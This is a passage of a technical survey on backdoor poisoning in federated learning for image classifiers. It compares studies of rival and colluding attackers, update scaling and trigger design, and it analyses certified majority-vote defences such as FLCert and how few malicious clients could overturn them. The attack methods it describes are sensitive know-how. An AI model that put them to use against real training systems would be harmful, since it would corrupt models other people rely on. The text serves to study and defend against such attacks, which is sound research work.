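On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the presence of rivals barely affected most attackers, but it greatly reduced one attacker's success. With eight attackers present, the 24×1 vertical line succeeded only 41.3% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, 49.3% on MNIST and 27.2% on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its shape makes it hard for the model to detect. Yet it must have succeeded at least 95% of the time alone on Fashion-MNIST, because lone attackers there averaged 99.4% over the eight triggers. The other seven attackers on Fashion-MNIST averaged 90.5% before the vertical line joined and 91.0% afterwards, so the harm fell almost entirely on the vertical-line attacker.

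On Tiny-ImageNet, two backdoors coexisted, with success rates of 89.3% and 86.3%. When a third attacker joined, the first backdoor stayed at 89.9%, but the other two were at only 4.5% and 1.9%. As more attackers joined, the first backdoor also weakened, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 51.5% to 38.3%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or the dataset had too many classes, for the model to learn the main task and several backdoors together.

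All of these attackers took part in every round, so eight attackers left only two of the ten places for honest clients. Under random selection, eight attackers would fill an average of 0.8 places per round. The results show how many backdoors one model can hold while the attackers keep renewing them, but they are a poor guide to what happens when eight attackers are selected at random.

The backdoors faded much faster in a variant where each attacker took part only once. The attackers appeared ten rounds apart and multiplied their updates by 100. Each backdoor worked on nearly all triggered images at first but had almost vanished by the time the next attacker appeared. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the mean success rate was 27.8% on Fashion-MNIST and below 4% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. By contrast, a lone attacker's enlarged update on CIFAR-10 left a backdoor that still worked on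 nearly 70% of images after 100 rounds.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the last of the eight triggers scored 99.3%, but only because the attack had broken the model. The model's accuracy on clean images was 0.5%, no better than giving every image the same answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a compromise in which all eight attackers took part for 100 rounds and multiplied their updates by 12.5. Mean success reached about 91% on Fashion-MNIST and 90% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 9.0%, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell to 19.7%.

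Two sets of the paper's results appear to contain errors. In the results for eight one-off attacks, the MNIST model has a clean accuracy of 77.8% and the CIFAR-10 model 96.3%. The MNIST model is the more accurate one elsewhere, so those two rows are probably swapped. For lone attackers with enlarged updates, the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST success rates are identical for all eight triggers, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

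Two standard defences did little against eight rival attackers in the runs with ordinary updates. Limiting the length of each update to 5 left the attacks' mean success rate at 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 84.7% on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 79.1%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attackers can still plant their triggers despite this defence. But no attacker enlarged its updates in these runs, so the limit may have affected very few of them. A tighter limit might have worked better, as it did for Sun and colleagues.

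Adding random noise to the updates lowered the attackers' mean success rate by 3 points on Fashion-MNIST and 5 on MNIST, and reduced accuracy by about 1 point. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate from 76.8% to 56.2%, but accuracy on clean images fell further, from 76.2% to 41.7%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Datta and colleagues found that backdoors failed once there were four attackers, but Nguyen and colleagues found that most still worked with eight attackers on the ten-class datasets. The difference is even more surprising because only the attackers who failed had agreed on a target class.

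The most important difference between the two setups is whose place a new attacker takes. In the shared pool, a new attacker takes part of the other attackers' 60%, so each attacker's portion shrinks and the total amount of poison stays fixed. In the federated experiment, a new attacker replaces an honest client, so every attacker keeps its full tenth of the average and the attackers' combined share grows.

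The toy model used earlier for backdoor strength can be extended to rivals. Suppose one attacker takes part in every round alongside nine honest clients, each of which wears away 5% of the backdoor. Its strength settles at:

0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.69

Now replace seven of the honest clients with rivals. If a rival's training also wears away 5%, nothing changes and the strength stays at 0.69. If a rival wears away 20%, because its own backdoor conflicts with the first, the strength settles at:

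0.1 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.40

The wear rates are invented, but they show that in this design an attacker does worse only if its rivals do more damage than the honest clients they replaced. The first trigger's results suggest that the rivals did no more damage than honest clients on MNIST but far more on Tiny-ImageNet. In the shared pool, an attacker would do worse even if its rivals' triggers had no effect on its own.

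Trigger design could also matter. The speckles in the shared pool were sparse at the usual poisoning rate and may be harder for a network to learn than a solid rectangle. Overlap between triggers doesn't seem to make a backdoor fail by itself. With all the rectangles in the same corner, the 4×6 and 6×4 triggers shared 16 of their 24 pixels, yet they scored 89.7% and 95.7% on Fashion-MNIST with all eight attackers present. Neither study tested the other's triggers, so how much trigger design contributed is unknown.

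The number of classes can't explain why the two studies disagree, because the backdoors in the shared pool collapsed on ten-class datasets. The number of classes might explain why Tiny-ImageNet differed from the other datasets in the federated experiment. But Tiny-ImageNet is also harder, and the model classified only about half of its clean images correctly with a single attacker present, so the class count is one of several possible explanations.

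### When different triggers look the same to the network

Li and colleagues tested rival attackers under more ordinary conditions and found that they interfered with each other much more. Three of 100 clients were malicious, each with a different target class, and the server picked 10 clients at random per round. The attacks ran for 100 rounds, so each attacker could expect to be picked about ten times and could not reinforce its backdoor in the rounds between. The trigger was a pattern blended into the whole image.

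With the most basic attack, the three attackers averaged 31.9% success on CIFAR-10, 32.6% on CIFAR-100 (similar photos in 100 classes) and 33.3% on German traffic signs. The gaps between the most and least successful attacker were 88, 94 and 98 percentage points, respectively, so on the traffic signs one attacker succeeded almost every time and the other two almost never. The winner was not always the same, and the success rates of rival attackers rose and fell against each other during training. The conflict also appeared when the three attackers used different attack methods.

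The proposed explanation starts from how a classifier works. Most of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final step assigns a class to those features. In a simplified example with only two features, ordinary trucks land near (1, 5) and ordinary birds near (5, 1). Training on the first attacker's patch sends patched images to an empty region near (9, 9), which the final step learns to label "bird". If a second attacker's patch also sends images to (9, 9), but with the label "truck", the final step can't assign both labels to the same region. The region gets the label of whichever attacker has more influence on the model at that moment.

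Li and colleagues say the rivals build similar "out-of-distribution" mappings, meaning that their triggered images end up close together and far from the real images of any class. The paper's most direct evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots of the network's features, in which different attackers' triggered images cluster together. These plots are suggestive at best, because reducing many dimensions to two can distort distances.

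Better evidence comes from attacks that keep the features apart. An older method called A3FL adjusts its trigger so that the backdoor survives attempts to make the model unlearn it. Li and colleagues found that this also happens to give each attacker its own region. Three attackers using A3FL averaged 99.5% on CIFAR-10, with a gap of only 0.2 points between them. But tuning a trigger to the model may also make the backdoor stronger in general, and that alone might explain why it survives rivals.

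Infighting can evidently leave no winner, or more than one attacker with partial success, instead of one dominant attacker. With the Chameleon attack on CIFAR-100, the average was 24.1% and the gap was 27.5 points, so none of the three attackers can have exceeded 43%. With the Neurotoxin attack on CIFAR-10, the average was 53.0%, which is more than a single successful attacker could produce.

Li's team also designed an attack, Mirage, that adjusts each attacker's trigger until triggered images produce features like those of genuine images from the target class. Genuine images of birds and trucks already occupy different regions of feature space, so attackers with different targets don't interfere with each other, even without communicating.

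Mirage's average success rate was above 97% across three datasets, each tested with no defence and with each of six defences. The lowest rate for any combination of dataset and defence setting was 92.3%. Without a defence, Mirage's success rate was still above 90% when training ended 900 rounds after the attack, although A3FL's backdoors lasted about as well. Mirage's advantage over A3FL was clearest against a defence designed to detect out-of-distribution backdoors. On CIFAR-100, this defence reduced A3FL's average to 37.1% but left Mirage's at 99.8%.

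Adding attackers barely reduced Mirage's success rate. From one attacker to five, the average fell from 99.1% to 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 99.2% on CIFAR-100. A network with a hundred classes can therefore hold at least five backdoors with different targets, so the number of classes alone is less likely to have caused the failure on Tiny-ImageNet. Five attackers is still a small number, and Li and colleagues did not test Mirage with eight or more.

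These results also help reconcile the two federated studies. Nguyen's attackers renewed their backdoors in every round, so a rival never had long to overwrite them. Li's attackers came back about once in ten rounds, and a rival's changes stayed in place until then. The triggers also differed, and a pattern blended into the whole image changes far more of it than a 24-pixel rectangle does.

### One adversary with several targets

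Even when one adversary controls all the malicious clients, their backdoors can conflict if each client trains only on its own trigger, as *Act in Collusion* shows. Three malicious clients took turns sending enlarged updates, so this was model poisoning. Each had its own target class and a trigger designed to be distinct from the others. When they trained separately, only one backdoor survived. When each client also trained on a few examples of its allies' triggers with their labels, all three worked:

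| Training of the malicious clients | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own trigger only | 7.3%, 99.98%, 3.6% | 0%, 99.96%, 0% | 0%, 99.96%, 0% |
| Own trigger plus examples of the allies' triggers | 96.9%, 94.5%, 99.3% | 91.2%, 95.8%, 92.3% | 98.7%, 99.8%, 99.3% |

The total number of poisoned images was the same in both cases, so the extra success came from mixing the examples. Average success rates over three repeated runs were a little lower, with 80.4% for the weakest backdoor. Thirty rounds after the attacks stopped, the weakest one still worked 67.8% of the time.

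On CIFAR-100, the attack noticeably lowered the model's accuracy, from 72% to about 53%. Separate training lowered it even more, to 45%.

*Act in Collusion* attributes the failures under separate training to malicious updates that pull the model in opposing directions. But the measured opposition was slight: in a preliminary test on traffic signs, the angles between the three clients' updates to the network's final layer were between 92 and 100 degrees. Updates at 90 degrees don't affect each other along their own directions, and they directly oppose each other only at 180 degrees. This conflict seems too small to reduce two backdoors to zero by itself, although the test measured only one layer.

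Overgeneralisation may be part of the explanation. A client's clean photos teach the model to classify normal images correctly, but if the client sees only its own trigger, nothing teaches the model to ignore other strange patterns, so it may learn that anything unusual means "bird". The model would then give the same answer for an ally's trigger, until the ally's own update changed how it responds to strange patterns. A few examples of the other triggers would prevent this. Overgeneralisation would also fit Li's finding that rival triggers end up in the same region of the network's features, and it could explain why Datta's defence works, since random patterns with correct labels teach the model to ignore strange patterns. It doesn't fit the results for the five attackers in Datta's pool who shared a target class, because overgeneralising should have helped them.

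Further tests in *Act in Collusion* suggest that overlapping triggers are a bigger problem than overlapping targets. When some clients shared a target class, average attack success on CIFAR-10 was 95.6%, about the same as with separate targets. When their triggers overlapped, one backdoor reached 95.4% and the other two scored 0%, although the paper's discussion mentions only one failure. Some trigger overlap is impossible to overcome, because a model that gives one answer per image can't map the same pattern to two classes.

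Simple ways of keeping triggers apart can be enough. Triangles in different positions averaged a 99.5% attack success rate on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.8% for the paper's own, less visible triggers. White blocks with different levels of transparency did much worse on traffic signs, where one of the three backdoors had a success rate of 3.4%. A coordinator can choose triggers with this in mind, while independent attackers would need luck or a method like Mirage.

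Even coordinated attackers eventually interfere with each other. The average success rate of their backdoors stayed at around 90% or higher with up to nine malicious clients, each with its own backdoor. It dropped to about 80% with 12 and 15 clients, and clean accuracy fell substantially. With 18, both backdoor success and clean accuracy collapsed. *Act in Collusion* attributes this to the model's limited capacity and growing competition between the backdoors. But adding clients also added more enlarged updates, which can ruin a model even when they all carry the same backdoor, so the experiment doesn't establish how many targets a model can accommodate.

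Separate targets can even help attackers avoid defences. *BAGEL* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared shared and separate targets in federated contrastive learning, where clients without labels jointly train an encoder, a network that turns images into features. Others can then build classifiers on it. An attacker trains the encoder to give triggered images nearly the same features as real examples of the target class, so that any classifier built on it inherits the backdoor.

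In one version of the attack, all the malicious clients had the same target, and in the other each had its own. Both versions had high success rates, but in tests of two defences, the version with separate targets was harder to stop. As with Mirage, each trigger makes the model produce features that already belong to a real class, which would help to keep the attackers from interfering with each other. The attackers could also target different classification tasks, each with its own classifier. They would then share the encoder but not the final step that assigns a class. Huang and colleagues assume that each attacker controls its client's whole training procedure and has a few example images from its target class, so their results don't show that clients could do the same by tampering with their data alone.

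## What does a majority vote over separately trained models guarantee?

A majority vote over separately trained models comes with a proof that holds whatever the attackers want and however they attack. This matters because a defender can't count on attackers interfering with each other. For each input, the proof gives a number of malicious clients, and no group of that size or smaller can change the prediction. The idea comes from centralised training, where the proof counts poisoned examples instead of malicious clients.

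### Splitting the training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies the same kind of vote to models trained on separate parts of one dataset. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a number, assigns each example to a part. For images, the method adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. With 50 parts, an image whose pixel values add up to 10,007 goes to part 7. An attacker who adds or removes other images can't change which part it goes to, because that depends only on its own pixels.

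Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part, and at most one model's vote. Altering an example can change two parts, since the new version may belong to a different part, so Levine and Feizi count it as one removal and one insertion.

The last column of this table gives the number of insertions or removals that the vote provably withstands on at least half of the test images, while also classifying them correctly:

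| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The vote can never withstand more changes than half the number of parts, so a strong guarantee needs many parts, but each model then has less data to learn from. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right on 93.4% of images, probably because the wrong answers are spread over the nine incorrect digits. CIFAR-10 is harder, and splitting its data more finely soon does more harm than good.

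Levine and Feizi think a similar guarantee would be hard to derive for federated averaging, because the relationship between a network's parameters and its predictions is so irregular.

### From poisoned examples to malicious clients

A guarantee against 509 changes may cover only a few malicious clients. If 1,000 clients share the 60,000 MNIST training images equally, each holds 60. Five clients that replace all their images make 300 removals and 300 insertions, and these 600 changes exceed the guarantee.

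Nothing limits a client to 60 images either. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) point out in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* that a single malicious client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes, so a guarantee against a fixed number of poisoned examples doesn't help here. One client could invent enough images to reach all 3,000 parts. It could also tamper with its update directly, which a guarantee about poisoned examples doesn't cover.

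Their remedy is to divide the clients instead of the examples. The proof then needs a limit on how many clients are malicious, but not on what each of them does. A malicious client may relabel ten photos, invent a million or multiply its update by 100.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, offer two ways of forming the groups:

- **Disjoint groups.** The server hashes each client's user ID, which puts every client in exactly one group.
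- **Random groups.** The server draws k clients at random for each group, so a client can belong to several groups or to none. The 2021 method worked this way.

The groups can train with FedAvg or any other federated method. User IDs stay fixed after registration, so a malicious client can't switch groups. A client that switched would change both the group it left and the group it joined, so it would count twice in the proof.

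An attacker may still control many clients. Cao and colleagues mention that one powerful computer could simulate a large number of phones. Each simulated phone counts as a malicious client, so the guarantee offers little protection in a system where anyone can register unlimited clients.

### The bound for disjoint groups

Suppose all clients are honest and the group models vote on one input. The winning class y gets n_y votes, and the runner-up z gets n_z. Then m of the clients turn malicious.

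1. Each malicious client belongs to one group, so together they spoil at most m group models.
2. The other groups contain the same clients as before and produce the same models, provided that training is reproducible. Cao and colleagues ensure this by fixing the seed of the random number generator.
3. In the worst case, every spoiled model used to vote for y and now votes for z. Class y keeps at least n_y − m votes, and z gets at most n_z + m.
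4. Class y still wins if n_y − m is greater than n_z + m. If the two are equal, the class with the smaller index number wins, so y also survives a tie if its number is smaller than z's.

Solving for m gives the certified security level, the largest number of malicious clients that provably can't change this prediction:

m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − t) / 2⌋

Here t is 1 if z has the smaller index and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula divides by two because each spoiled model takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two.

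Take 20 group models that classify a photo of a truck. Twelve vote "truck", six vote "bird" and two vote "cat". The worst case develops like this:

| Malicious clients | Truck | Bird | Cat | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 | truck |
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 2 | truck |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | truck |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 2 | whichever of truck and bird has the smaller index |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 | bird |

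If "truck" has the smaller index, the certified security level is ⌊6/2⌋ = 3. If "bird" does, it is ⌊5/2⌋ = 2. The worst case leaves the two "cat" votes unchanged, because switching a "cat" vote to "bird" only adds a vote for "bird", while switching a "truck" vote to "bird" also takes one from "truck".

The third step assumes that all the malicious clients push this photo towards the same class. Colluding attackers may well do that, but independent attackers usually won't, because a photo with one attacker's patch needn't activate another's backdoor. The bound still holds for independent attackers, but it may greatly overstate the danger.

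### What the guarantee covers

Each input has its own certified security level. For a backdoor attack, the relevant input is the photo with the patch on it. The vote guarantees that a few malicious clients can't change the answer that honest clients' models would give for that photo.

This helps only if the patch doesn't confuse honest models. Cao and colleagues computed FLCert's certified accuracy on ordinary test inputs and on inputs with a trigger, and the results were similar. They explain that triggers are usually small, to avoid notice, and that a model trained without them mostly ignores them. A trigger that covered half the truck could change the answer without any poisoning, and the vote would not prevent that.

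The guarantee applies to wrong predictions as well as correct ones. If models trained without malicious clients would classify the truck as a bird by 12 votes to 6, a few malicious clients can't change that result either. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and whose certified security level is at least a given number of malicious clients.

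Certified accuracy is a cautious figure because it is calculated as if the attacker could pick the most damaging set of clients separately for each test input. A real attacker controls the same clients throughout, and the clients that can change one prediction may not be in the groups needed to change another.

Researchers compute these figures by training the group models with honest clients only and then counting votes. The operator of a real system can't be sure that training was honest, but can apply the same argument starting from votes that may be poisoned. This lets the operator check individual predictions without knowing who is malicious, as long as the assumed limit on malicious clients is right. Suppose the operator sees 12 votes for "truck" and 6 for "bird", and assumes that at most two clients are malicious. Replacing those two with honest clients would change at most two votes,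 so "truck" would still win by at least 10 to 8.

### The bound for random groups

With random groups, a malicious client can spoil several models, so the proof works with shares of all possible groups. From n clients, one can form C(n, k) different groups of k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. If m clients are malicious, C(n − m, k) of the groups contain none of them. The share of groups with at least one malicious client is therefore:

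1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Let p_y and p_z be the shares of all possible group models that vote for the winner and the runner-up when everyone is honest. In the worst case, p_y falls by the share of spoiled groups and p_z rises by the same amount. The prediction is safe if:

p_y − p_z > 2 − 2 × C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

With 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and groups of two, the share of groups without a malicious client is (900 × 899) / (1,000 × 999), or about 0.81, so the required gap is 0.38. If the server instead divides the clients into 500 disjoint groups, the 100 malicious clients can spoil 100 groups, a fifth of the total, and the required gap is 0.40.

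Random groups do slightly better here because some of them contain two malicious clients, and the second spoils no additional model. The bound for disjoint groups must cover the case where every malicious client is in a different group. Levine and Feizi made a similar comparison for training labels. With 60,000 labels in total, 200 of them flipped, and 50 labels per model, random selection spoils 15.4% of models, while disjoint parts spoil at most 16.7%.

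With random groups, the server can't train a model for every possible group, because one hundred clients can form about 17 trillion groups of ten. It trains models for only a sample of the groups and estimates p_y from them. Because the estimate can be wrong, the guarantee is probabilistic. In both papers by Cao's team, the chance that any test input gets an incorrect certified security level is at most 0.1%.

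That caution weakens the guarantee when few models are sampled. With 10,000 test images, a 0.1% chance of error overall leaves one in ten million for each image. Even if all 20 sampled models agree, one can then conclude only that at least 45% of all possible models would vote the same way. That is less than half, so the method gives no answer. This explains why Cao and colleagues could not certify predictions against even one malicious client on CIFAR-10 with 20 random groups. Disjoint groups need no such estimate.

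With 500 groups, disjoint groups gave higher certified accuracy when few clients were malicious, and random groups did better when many were. The formulas give the same pattern at the extreme, where all 500 models agree. On a test set of 10,000 images, a unanimous vote is certified against up to 270 malicious clients out of 1,000 with random groups of two, and up to 249 or 250 with disjoint groups, depending on the tie-break.

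### How much accuracy the proofs certify

In 2021, Cao and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST with 20 malicious clients among 1,000. They trained 500 models, each on a random group of ten clients. A single model trained with FedAvg was more accurate when all clients were honest, but its certified accuracy was zero with one malicious client.

That zero describes the worst case, in which one client sends an enlarged update that dominates the average. Clients that only mislabel their photos have far less effect, as Bagdasaryan's experiments showed. Cao and colleagues note that they could not include averaging rules designed to resist unusual updates in the comparison, because nobody knew whether those rules had a certified accuracy above zero.

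The voting method's certified accuracy also fell to zero once 61 clients were malicious, but no attack caused this. Even if all 500 models agree, the estimated gap between winner and runner-up is at most 0.9366. Certifying a prediction against 60 malicious clients requires a gap of 0.9259, and certifying it against 61 requires 0.9373, so the method could not have certified any prediction against more than 60 in that set-up, however accurate the models were.

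FLCert's best-known result is a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST with 100 malicious clients out of 1,000, using 500 disjoint groups. The increase from 20 to 100 malicious clients comes mainly from smaller groups, since the vote has to withstand the corruption of about a fifth of its models in both cases. Twenty malicious clients appear in 18.4% of all possible groups of ten, while 100 appear in at most 20% of the 500 disjoint groups, which contain two clients on average.

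Small groups like these work because handwritten digits are easy to learn. Hashing makes group sizes uneven. If the server assigns 1,000 clients to 500 groups by hashing alone, about 68 groups will have no clients.

The 81% probably applies to clients with similar mixes of digits. When half the images of each digit went to a tenth of the clients (a non-IID split), the same method reached at most 74% with the same numbers of groups and malicious clients. In the 2021 experiments, certified accuracy with 10 malicious clients was still 83% when 90% of each digit's images went to a tenth of the clients.

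Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) propose a different way of grouping clients in *CARVY-FL* and compare it with FLCert in a more demanding test. They divided 100 clients, each with images of only two digits, into 20 groups. A random group of five clients has, on average, images of about two thirds of the digits, so roughly a third of the models voting on any given digit were never trained on it.

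With 50 training images per client, FLCert's accuracy was 89.7% with no malicious clients. Its certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to two malicious clients, above 60% with three and above 40% with four. If all 20 models had voted correctly, the vote could have been certified against nine or ten malicious clients. The results also varied with the random grouping of clients, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points at four malicious clients. Cao and colleagues had found little variation over 50 runs, but they used 500 groups and less uneven data.

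Experimental results differ from the proofs. Cao and colleagues ran existing attacks against 200 groups on the non-IID version of MNIST. With few or no malicious clients, a single model was generally about as accurate as the vote or more accurate, and attacks on it succeeded less often. The vote did better when there were more malicious clients. With FLTrust, a training method in which the server scores updates against its own small clean dataset, both the single model and the vote withstood the attacks.

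Nakada and colleagues used a stronger attack that combined poisoned images with enlarged updates. One to three malicious clients out of 100 were enough to bring the attack success rate on a single model close to 100%. Under FLCert, ten malicious clients landed in 8.7 of the 20 groups on average, whereas the proof must assume they land in ten groups.

Training the group models does not have to take more work per client than training a single model. In one comparison, the single model needed 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each, while the group models needed 100 rounds with every client taking part. Each client did about 100 rounds of work either way, and the vote's certified accuracy was within a percentage point of the best it reached with longer training.

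Voting needs a lot of storage and computation at prediction time, because the system has to store every group model and run all of them on each input. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) lists this storage as a drawback of the 2021 method. Cao and colleagues consider the burden acceptable, since one can compress the models and run them in parallel. This argument is more convincing for a data centre than for a phone that would have to hold 500 models.

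### What it means for the bound to be tight

Both papers by Cao's team prove that the certified security level for random groups is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a higher level from the vote shares without assuming something about how the groups train their models. For any number of malicious clients above that level, the proofs construct a training algorithm that gives the same votes when every client is honest but produces a tie or a different winner under attack.

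The proof covers only random groups, but the same result is easy to show for disjoint groups. In the truck example, suppose the training method lets any one client control its group's vote. Four malicious clients, one in each of four groups that voted "truck", can then make "bird" win 10 votes to 8. If ties go to "bird", three are enough. No proof that allows for such a training method could therefore establish a stronger guarantee than the formula gives.

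The proof that the bound is tight uses a training algorithm built to fail. A real one may be much harder to corrupt, so one malicious client more than the bound allows won't necessarily change the prediction. Tightness also doesn't show that voting is the best defence, since it only concerns what one can prove about this vote.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoned data any defence can withstand in centralised training. If the conjecture is true and the models in Deep Partition Aggregation learn from as little data as possible, the method comes within a constant factor of that limit. But the conjecture is unproven, a constant factor can be large, and the limit applies to poisoned examples, not malicious clients.

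Certifying a prediction against more malicious clients with the same votes would require facts about the training, such as how far a client can shift its group's model if it only mislabels its photos. Cao and colleagues' proof doesn't use such facts. They call this a limitation of FLCert and leave addressing it to future work.

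## How can a small minority of clients overturn the vote?

The server counts one vote per model, not one per client. Suppose it divides 1,000 clients into 20 groups of 50, trains one model per group, and an attacker controls one client in each of 11 groups. If each of those clients can make its group's model answer "bird", the attacker wins the vote 11 to 9 with 1.1% of the clients, even though the other 539 clients in those 11 groups are honest.

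### How many groups an attacker can reach

For simplicity, we assume that every group model would label the patched photo "truck" if all clients were honest, and that a single malicious client is enough to make its group's model label it "bird". The attacker then needs a malicious client in more than half of the groups, or in exactly half if ties go to "bird".

It needs the fewest clients if each one is in a different group. But the server assigns clients by hashing their user IDs, so an attacker can't choose their groups, and some of them will end up together. With N groups, a given client misses a given group with probability 1 − 1/N. On average, m malicious clients therefore reach this share of the groups:

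1 − (1 − 1/N)^m

Setting it to 0.5 gives the last column of this table, which is for 1,000 clients:

| Groups | Average clients per group | Attackers needed for just over half the groups, if all are in different groups | Attackers who reach half the groups on average under random hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 251 (25.1%) | 346 (34.6%) |
| 200 | 5 | 101 (10.1%) | 138 (13.8%) |
| 20 | 50 | 11 (1.1%) | 14 (1.4%) |

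These figures are this report's own calculations from the two assumptions, not experimental results. For ten attackers and 20 groups, the formula predicts that the attackers reach 8.0 groups, slightly fewer than the 8.7 that Nakada and colleagues counted. Some of the difference may arise because they put one client in each group before assigning the rest by hashing.

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of clients. If a system with 20 groups grows from 1,000 to 100,000 clients, 14 attackers still reach half the groups, although they now make up 0.014% of all clients. Recruiting more honest clients helps only by making each group larger, which reduces a lone attacker's influence within it.

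### Can one client turn its group?

Dividing the clients into groups increases an attacker's influence on the one model it can reach. If 1,000 clients all take part in training a single model, an attacker's share of the average is 1/1,000. With 500, 200 or 20 groups, that share rises to 1/2, 1/5 or 1/50.

Attackers can make up for their small share of clients by enlarging their updates, and small groups make this easier. Nakada's attackers multiplied their updates by the number of clients in the group divided by the number of malicious clients in it. A lone attacker therefore needs a factor of 5 in a group of five, but a factor of 1,000 if all 1,000 clients train a single model. An update scaled by the smaller factor is also harder to distinguish from an unusual honest update.

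For a client that only mislabels its photos, the assumption is less safe. The toy model of backdoor strength from earlier gives a rough idea. If every client takes part in every round, and honest training wears away 5% of the backdoor per round, the strength settles at these values:

| Clients in the group | One attacker | Two attackers in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no division) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
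| 50 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

If the patch needs a strength of 0.40 to turn "truck" into "bird", one attacker can capture a group of two or five clients, but a group of 50 takes two attackers. Capturing 11 of the 20 groups then takes 22 attackers, placed two to a group. With random hashing, it takes about 34 attackers for half the groups to contain at least two. That is only 3.4% of the clients, but more than twice the 14 in the first table.

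In the main experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a single attacker was one of the ten clients in every round. Its backdoor worked on 96.8% of triggered images on MNIST and 61.3% on CIFAR-10, without the attacker enlarging its updates. A client with a tenth of the influence can therefore plant a backdoor in a model, at least on easy images.

An attacker share of one thirtieth may be too small for a backdoor to work. Sun's backdoor mostly failed at that share once update size was limited, although honest clients in that experiment held correctly labelled target images. No comparable measurement exists for one client in 50 that only mislabels its photos, so the figures for 20 groups are the least certain in the table.

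Large federations weaken the assumption further. Cao and colleagues also tested FLCert on next-word prediction with 80,000 Reddit users in 500 groups, or about 160 users per group. In each of 1,000 rounds, the server selected 2.5% of a group's clients, or about four. A lone attacker would take part in about 25 rounds and contribute a quarter of the average each time. Honest clients would have around 39 rounds in between to weaken its backdoor.

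A backdoor in a captured group's model may also work on only some triggered photos. If it works on 61.3% of triggered photos, as the one on CIFAR-10 did, an attacker with 11 of 20 groups gets fewer than seven votes on a typical photo. The attacker would need about 17 groups to get more than half of the votes.

### What happened when researchers attacked the vote

In the MNIST tests mentioned earlier, with 1,000 clients in 200 groups, FLCert generally did no better than a single model when there were few attackers, but it did better when there were many. The attackers used the trigger from *BadNets*, with "0" as the target class. They could do more than poison data, because they followed Bagdasaryan's attack, which also enlarges updates.

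Captured groups can't be the only cause of the vote's early disadvantage, because it sometimes appeared with no malicious clients. The attack success rate also includes errors that no attacker caused. A model trained by about five clients makes more of these errors than one trained by 1,000, and voting doesn't remove them all.

Small groups also make it harder to discard unusual updates. Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with several rules for combining updates, including some that ignore outliers. Hashing 1,000 clients into 200 groups leaves about 12% with two clients or fewer. If two clients send very different updates, the server can't tell which is the outlier. A few attackers stand out far more clearly when all 1,000 clients train a single model.

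Nakada's single model had no such early advantage, and as few as one to three attackers could compromise it. The server weighted every update equally, so nothing limited the influence of the enlarged ones. Cao's finding covers several training rules, some of which resist a few outliers, and this may explain the difference.

Nakada and colleagues also tested the case where attackers reach half the groups. When testing their own grouping method, they spread the malicious clients over as many groups as possible. With 10 or 11 attackers and 20 groups, the attack sometimes succeeded more often against their method than against FLCert's random hashing. This is expected, because ten attackers spread out this way reach ten groups, while ten assigned by random hashing reach fewer than nine on average. Ten groups were enough to win because the target was class 0 and ties went to the class with the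 smallest index.

Each of Nakada's attackers trained on 900 images, all poisoned with a 3×3 patch in the corner, while honest clients had at most 500 images each. This training data and the enlarged updates make it much more plausible that one attacker can corrupt a group than if the attacker only mislabeled some of its own photos. Neither team tested that weaker attack against a vote.

### Winning with six votes out of twenty

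So far, we have assumed that honest models agree. When they don't, an attacker can win with far fewer than half the votes, because the prediction with the most votes wins even without a majority.

Suppose 20 honest group models classify a blurry photo of a truck as follows: seven vote "truck", three "bird", three "cat", three "ship", two "dog" and two "deer". "Truck" wins. Now three attackers each turn one of the groups that voted "truck":

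| | Truck | Bird | Cat | Ship | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest models | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| After three groups change | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

"Bird" wins with only six of the 20 votes. Three of those six were honest mistakes, and ten other votes were spread over classes that couldn't win. If the models had all agreed on another class before the attack, the same attacker would have needed 11 groups.

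The attackers can succeed without capturing exactly the right groups. For example, if two of the captured groups would otherwise have voted "truck" and the third "cat", "bird" wins by six votes to five. If the three captured groups are chosen at random from the 20, "bird" wins outright 21% of the time and ties for first place 33% of the time, so its overall chance is about 55% if ties go to "bird".

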